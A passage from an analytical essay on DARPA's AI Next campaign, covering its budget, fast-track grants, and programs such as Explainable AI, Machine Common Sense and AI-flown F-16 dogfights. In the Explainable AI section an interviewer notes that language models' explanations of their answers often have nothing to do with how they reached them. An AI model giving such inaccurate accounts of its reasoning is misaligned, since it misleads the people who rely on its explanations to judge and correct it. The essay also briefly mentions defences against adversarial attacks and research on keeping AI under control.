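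Some existing programs may also have been relabeled as AI. For *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, Cornillie searched the whole Pentagon research budget for terms such as "machine learning". Of 254 AI activities carried over from 2019, more than 70 had shown no recognizable AI component the year before. Cornillie acknowledged that some may have added AI to older tools. The count is a reason to be careful with DARPA's totals, but it covers the entire Pentagon and is not evidence that DARPA inflated them.

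### What the campaign contained

Highnam later said the $400 million a year was for applying AI, advancing the state of the art and exploring ahead, MeriTalk reported. DARPA also listed five technical areas: putting AI to new uses, making it more reliable, protecting it from deliberate deception, running it with less power and data, and developing the next generation of methods. A DARPA spokesperson told Cornillie that most of the money would go to basic and applied research, so a military service would still have to turn any result into equipment.

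DARPA set measurable goals within individual programs. In October 2018 it started Machine Common Sense, which took two approaches to giving computers everyday knowledge. One group of researchers would build models that learn about objects, places and people as infants do, and test them against milestones from developmental psychology. Another would build a store of common-sense knowledge from the web and test it with questions that an average adult can answer. But these programs did not have to produce components for a larger machine by a set date, as programs under the 1983 timeline did.

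DARPA's counts of its AI programs vary. In the announcement, it counted more than 20 programs advancing AI and more than 60 applying it. Walker put the total at 80 of the agency's 250 programs, which is consistent with those figures. In a written statement in March 2019, Highnam counted more than 24 programs advancing AI, but gave the number applying it as more than 55 in one place and more than 60 in another. DARPA later described the campaign itself as "some 50 new and existing programs" in *AI Next*.

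The figure of 50 falls between the number of programs advancing AI in 2018 and the larger number that used it. It probably covers the original 20 or so, the programs that DARPA started afterwards and some of the applied work. DARPA would then have left out programs in which AI was only a tool, contrary to Walker's description of a plan covering all its AI investments. DARPA has not explained the difference, and it seems to have defined the campaign loosely from the start.

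### Comparison with earlier and private spending

AI Next and Strategic Computing cost about the same after inflation. Strategic Computing's $1 billion was spread over ten years, so 1988, the midpoint and the year of its largest budget, is a fair year to convert from. The US consumer price index averaged 118.3 in 1988 and 251.1 in 2018, a 2.12-fold increase, so the earlier program cost about $2.1 billion in 2018 dollars. Converting each year's spending separately would be more exact but would be unlikely to change the result much.

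AI Next was to run for half as long as Strategic Computing and spend about $400 million a year, compared with $210 million. It also concentrated more on AI. Strategic Computing spent roughly $20 million a year on AI research in the mid-1980s, or about $45 million in 2018 dollars. That figure excludes military applications, whereas AI Next's total includes applied work, so comparing the two overstates the gap in AI spending.

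The private sector had changed far more. Stanford University's AI Index for 2019 put worldwide investment in AI start-ups at about $40 billion in 2018, a hundred times DARPA's annual AI budget. That figure excludes what companies such as Google spent on their own research. Walker said the agency would build on private work and take on problems too risky for companies or that offered too little short-term profit.

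### AI Exploration

DARPA announced AI Exploration in July 2018 to fund small, risky projects, and later made it a key part of the campaign. DARPA would publish a topic, choose proposals and have researchers at work within three months. A normal DARPA competition took six to nine months just to reach a contract. Researchers would then have 18 months and up to $1 million per award to find out whether their idea was feasible.

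By March 2019 DARPA had run six of these competitions and invested about $45 million. Highnam testified that it was awarding contracts within 90 days, which met its target for speed. DARPA was still using the scheme after a series of AI workshops in 2023.

Small projects of this kind lose little money when they fail. Strategic Computing had paid for a whole land vehicle before anyone had a reliable way to find the edge of a road. Under AI Exploration, DARPA could have spent $1 million on that problem first. But a feasibility study only shows that an idea might work, and someone still has to pay for years of development afterward.

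### Security clearances in a week

The announcement contained two aims that an outsider could check. DARPA said the campaign "may" explore ways to vet people for security clearances in a week and to accredit software in a day. *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Highnam, 2018), a set of slides from October, listed both as challenges to "inspire" researchers, along with designing chips ten times faster and bridging breaks in the spinal cord. The two aims were closer to ambitions than promises, and DARPA never gave a target year for either.

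The work on clearances appears in the 2020 budget under Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, a new program for which DARPA requested $24.1 million. The request also covered software accreditation and technology for restoring movement to patients with nervous system damage. DARPA planned only preliminary work on clearances for the first year. It would study how investigators judge whether someone is trustworthy, identify the steps that needed little human involvement, and find data for training AI to assist with interviews.

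DARPA soon stopped mentioning the one-week target for clearance vetting. Its campaign page, *AI Next Campaign*, lists vetting as a key area but gives no deadline. DARPA has since marked the campaign complete on that page without reporting a result. The government has not come close to the target, and in late 2024 a top-secret clearance still took well over six months on average.

### Software accreditation in a day

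In May 2019, DARPA also announced Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) in *Expediting Software Certification for Military Systems, Platforms* (2019). DARPA did not present ARCOS as part of AI Next, but the program addressed the same problem of certifying software.

Before the military uses software, evaluators read many documents to decide whether it is safe and meets the required standards. The evaluators have different experience and biases, and the standards can be vague. They also have to examine a component again each time it goes into a new system, even if it has already passed elsewhere.

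ARCOS was meant to automate this in three steps. Its tools would generate evidence about the software, for example by proving mathematically that a program cannot perform a forbidden operation. They would store the evidence with a record of its source. They would then assemble it into an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence, and estimate how much confidence the argument deserves. DARPA planned to test the tools on a single software module, then on several working together, and finally on a realistic military system.

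GE (2022), which led a $10.5 million project under ARCOS, wrote that recertifying even modest changes to code could take a year and cost $5 million. Doing it in a day would be about 365 times faster. In June 2024, ARCOS was still developing its tools, and a DARPA official still called the approval process "very laborious" (C4ISRNET, *DARPA sees automated tools helping streamline software certification*, 2024).

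Researchers have since put the ARCOS tools online for others to use, according to Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*, but Vanderbilt gives no figure for the time they save. Even if the tools let evaluators check the evidence in a day, the whole process could still take months, because developers would have to produce designs that the tools can read and an official would have to accept the risk of using the software.

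## What AI Next produced and how the field moved

DARPA lists AI Next as complete, but the campaign's page names no individual programs. Most evidence about what the campaign achieved comes from DARPA or from researchers it paid. Explainable AI, Machine Common Sense and Air Combat Evolution are three programs with published tests.

The programs' links to the campaign vary. Explainable AI was already under way when AI Next began. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) shows that its manager, David Gunning, briefed possible contractors in August 2016. Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018) described Machine Common Sense as part of AI Next. Air Combat Evolution's link is unclear because its program page, DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution*, does not mention the campaign. The program applied existing AI to air combat, so it belongs to AI Next only if the campaign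 covered all of DARPA's AI work, as Walker had said it did.

### Explainable AI

Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that the goal was AI whose decisions users could understand and "appropriately" trust. Appropriate trust means relying on the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Some teams built models with a simpler structure, and others trained neural networks to learn features that people could understand. Still others left the trained model unchanged, varied its inputs and inferred a simpler model that behaved roughly the same way.

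One team that tried to explain its AI's behavior found no coherent strategy behind it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that learned to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The program played well and seemed to turn down side streets at the last moment to escape. The researchers wanted to be able to say, for example, that it had gone west to avoid an enemy and would otherwise have kept going straight. But when they changed the situation to check, the program's reactions followed no pattern.

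After much debugging, Druce and colleagues began to suspect the player rather than their explanation software. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere. Its score fell sharply every time, even when there were no enemies to avoid. The program had memorized good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for new ones. They compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because it is in the script and has no idea what to do in any other scene.

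The result was valuable because ordinary testing had missed the fault. It also showed that an explanation can't make an unreliable system reliable. More varied training did help. In another game, after training on 10,000 versions of the environment, one learning method coped with 90 percent of new versions, and the method used for Amidar coped with 80 percent.

The same team then tested explanations on people who played a small battle in the game StarCraft II. Each player commanded two groups of five marines and could hand one group to an AI that was good in some situations and bad in others. After seeing explanations of the AI's past decisions, players predicted its strengths and weaknesses better and scored more points. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. But they had already abandoned a more complicated version, still simpler than a real battle, because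 nobody could explain the AI it required to a non-specialist in about an hour.

The program's user studies involved 12,700 people, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Matt Turek, who ran the program in its last years. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make users perform worse.

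The preference for explanations is weak evidence that the explanations worked. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used a chess-teaching assistant and found that most explanations made users more satisfied, regardless of quality. The StarCraft study is more convincing because it measured what people did.

A medical study shows how hard it is to choose the right measure. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a tool that explained an algorithm's diagnosis of collapsed lung by showing radiologists similar images. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's actual condition. The tool was meant to teach them how the algorithm behaved, and it did, but the result does not show that they made better diagnoses.

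Some of the methods also improved the AI itself. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, checked whether the part of an image that a model relied on resembled the evidence it had relied on in training. The check raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85 percent on birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. Turek's slides list GE Healthcare as a commercial partner but no military system that had adopted the program's methods.

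Explainable AI helped establish a research field, but the field did not solve the problem. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that popular tools confuse correlation with causation and sometimes highlight variables statistically unrelated to the outcome. In CSIS's interview *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Turek said much work remained. The interviewer, Gregory Allen, added that a language model will readily explain its answer, but that the explanation often has nothing to do with how it reached that answer.

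### Machine Common Sense

People know without being told that an elephant won't fit through a doorway. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, Gunning (2018) called machines' lack of such common sense perhaps the biggest barrier to more general AI. The Cyc project had spent 35 years encoding common sense as logical statements without producing a generally useful service, because rigid symbols never quite matched the concepts people use.

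Gunning proposed starting instead with what infants understand in their first 18 months. They expect an object to hold together, move along a continuous path and move only when something touches it. Psychologists discover these expectations by showing infants an impossible event and timing how long they look, since infants look longer at what surprises them. A computer model can process the same video and score how surprising it is, so researchers can give infants and machines the same test.

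*Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), which DARPA helped fund, compared infants with neural networks. In one task, 11-month-old infants watched a simple shape move repeatedly to one of two objects. The researchers then swapped the objects. Infants looked longer when the shape went to the old location, which suggests they had expected it to want the object, not the location. They also looked longer when a shape that had always moved efficiently took a needless detour. The neural networks failed to capture what the infants knew.

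The infants didn't pass every test either. In three other tasks, including one that tested whether they expected a new character to share the first one's goal, they showed no significant difference in surprise. So the benchmark measures a few basic expectations well, but it is less certain as a measure of infant common sense as a whole.

The program's robots did better. DARPA (2022) reported that a robot hand trained in simulation could grasp more than 93 percent of unfamiliar objects, compared with 78 percent for existing methods. A two-legged robot called Cassie, which fell immediately before it was trained for the task, learned to walk on a treadmill while carrying sloshing liquids and shifting weights. A four-legged robot adapted to changing terrain without cameras.

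Balance and grip are useful skills, but they fall far short of the understanding that the elephant and doorway example requires. The robots also learned them in simulation, through the kind of machine learning whose limits DARPA had given as a reason for the campaign.

David Moore, a psychologist from the program's evaluation team, later gave a talk billed as a "post-mortem evaluation". According to the notice for it, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, the talk would cover weaknesses in AI that the program had exposed and the value of the program's tests. Moore helped run the evaluation, so the talk was not an independent review.

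### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program set out to make pilots trust AI by having it fly dogfights, or close-range air battles. Strategic Computing's Pilot's Associate was supposed to advise a pilot who flew the aircraft, whereas Air Combat Evolution had the AI fly so that the pilot could choose targets and direct several aircraft.

The work began in simulation. Eight teams spent less than a year training AI pilots, and in August 2020 an AI pilot from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the program's manager describing the simulation as a "limited environment". One limitation was that the AI had perfect information about both aircraft (Aviation Today, 2020), a large advantage that no pilot has in combat.

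DARPA and the Air Force then put AI in control of a modified F-16 called the X-62A, with safety pilots on board who could switch it off. The aircraft made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). DARPA (2023) reported that the first flights revealed some differences from the simulations but no major problems. Later in 2023 the AI fought a piloted F-16, in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) called the first test of its kind.

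*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, whereas GE had said that recertifying even modest changes to military software could take a year. The team could probably change the software so quickly because a person on board could stop the AI, a protection that an uncrewed aircraft would not have.

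The flights show that AI can fly a fighter safely at close quarters under test conditions. It is unclear how well the AI fights, because officials declined to give its win-loss record, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense. The Test Pilot School was helping to measure how much pilots trusted the AI, but DARPA's announcement of the dogfights included no figures on trust.

Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that the Air Force expects to use the lessons in uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. DARPA has also started a successor program, AIR, for combat beyond visual range. Both are closer to a military user than anything Explainable AI produced. Turek said air combat suited AI partly because physics limits what an aircraft can do and no child will run out in front of it. DARPA's land vehicle of the 1980s had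 to operate in a much less predictable environment.

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program developed defenses against tricks like the sticker on the stop sign. It released open-source tools and gave some to the Pentagon's central AI office, though Turek did not say how much the tools had reduced the risk in military systems.

### Adoption across DARPA

In 2018 Walker counted 80 AI programs among DARPA's 250, or about a third. Kathleen Fisher, who ran the agency's information office, said in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023) that by October 2023 roughly 70 percent of the agency's programs involved AI "in some way or another".

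This increase is weak evidence of whether AI Next succeeded. A program that uses a commercial image classifier to sort photographs counts the same as one that invents a new kind of AI. Companies were improving AI quickly in those years, so DARPA's managers would have used more of it even without the campaign. What counted as AI may also have changed, since Turek's 70 percent figure in 2024 included autonomy.

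The number of programs that advance AI is a better guide to DARPA's own research effort. It rose from more than 20 in 2018 to more than 30, according to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. DARPA also kept its spending promise, investing more than $2 billion through AI Next, according to the same page. Neither figure measures what the research achieved.

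### The bet against scaling

In 2018, DARPA argued that adapting to new situations would take a third wave of AI, beyond the statistical learning of the second. But two of the three aims Highnam listed for the campaign in July 2019 were to make second-wave systems more robust and to apply them more widely, according to DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019).

Meanwhile, companies made statistical learning far more powerful by training larger models on more data to predict the next word or word fragment. Supporters of this scaling argue that a model can keep getting better at prediction only by building an internal picture of the world, which would eventually make it intelligent. In the 2024 interview, Turek called this a hypothesis and was skeptical that scaling would lead to human-level intelligence. He thought better algorithms and model designs would be "critical". But he said he had never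 been less certain about the right technical approach, and he wanted DARPA to hedge by funding both large language models and alternatives.

ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, tests something close to the ability that DARPA thought was missing. Each puzzle shows a few grids of colored squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero. In December 2024, nine months after Turek's interview, OpenAI's o3 scored over 75 percent.

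One argument in DARPA's defense is that the newest systems differ from the old ones in more than size. AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go player in 2016, already combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and worked through problems step by step. So Turek was probably right that bigger models alone would not be enough.

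But the additions mostly extended machine learning, and much of the gain came from giving models more computing time for each answer, which is another form of scaling. DARPA correctly identified the weakness of AI in 2018 but was mostly wrong about how to fix it.

The case for separate military research is stronger. A model that adapts well to a puzzle may still fail when an enemy tries to deceive it. Turek pointed out that the armed forces often cannot choose where they use AI, that some of their devices have no connection to a data center, and that a recommendation to kill someone must meet a higher standard than a document summary. Chollet did not design ARC-AGI-1 to test any of this. AI has become much better at adapting since 2018, but performance guarantees and trustworthy explanations are still unsolved.

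### The warning of 2021

Ciocca and colleagues, who supported military AI, warned in 2021 that its promoters were putting the Pentagon at risk of another hype cycle. They thought expectations were too high and setbacks were inevitable, and that leaders who would not tolerate failure might then abandon useful research and let rivals get ahead.

No such collapse has followed. In 2023 DARPA started AI Forward, an initiative on trustworthy AI. About 200 people attended two workshops and produced some 800 ideas, which they narrowed to 35. DARPA planned three small research projects based on some of the results, one more than it had originally intended.

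In June 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced a larger effort in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). They had agreed on 15 research challenges with AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. The challenges involve understanding AI systems, keeping them under control and defending them against attack. University teams will work on them using computing power and models from the companies, and the organizers will revise the list every six months. Explainable AI had already worked on understanding AI systems and GARD on defending them, so the new program also suggests that both left much undone.

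Carchidi reports in *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined By Machine Learning* that federal spending on AI research more than tripled between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, to $1.8 billion. DARPA's own request, however, was $322.1 million for 2024, compared with $459 million for 2021. The two requests may cover different things, so the lower figure is not firm evidence of a cut.

The absence of a collapse does not prove that Ciocca and colleagues were wrong to warn of one. But they underestimated how much commercial success would protect military research. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, officials could see that AI was improving, regardless of how DARPA's programs had fared. In the 1980s, DARPA cut its own spending after the commercial market failed. This time the market grew, so DARPA has not yet had to defend its AI research during a commercial slump.

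### Strategic Computing and the race for general AI

In a paper published by the New Lines Institute, a think tank, Carchidi uses Strategic Computing to argue against a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. A congressional commission on China recommended such a program in 2024. In the early 1980s, officials saw expert systems succeed at narrow tasks and concluded that machine intelligence was close. Carchidi thinks officials are now making the same mistake about machine learning. The paper instead recommends research on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic, including at a new institute funded by the National Science Foundation.

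Carchidi's best evidence is a test of planning how to stack blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview model solved 97.8 percent of the standard problems but only 37.3 percent when researchers disguised them. Fast Downward, an older symbolic planner, solved every version, cost far less to run and could guarantee that its answers were correct. For a military system, that guarantee may matter more than a wider range of abilities.

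The rest of the technical case has dated badly. Carchidi also cites o1-preview's 21 percent score on ARC-AGI-1 as a sign of fundamental limits, but o3 scored much higher a few months later, which makes that claim hard to defend. The history doesn't clearly support neuro-symbolic AI either, since Strategic Computing's best result came from statistical learning. A government that picked neuro-symbolic AI as the next dominant method would be making the same kind of guess.

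A better argument against a federal AGI crash program is that it would mostly duplicate work that companies are already doing. Carchidi reports that large companies planned to spend $320 billion on AI and data centers in 2025 alone, about a thousand times DARPA's AI request for 2024. Strategic Computing, by contrast, paid for research that few others would fund. The military problems in AI Forge also attract much less commercial money.
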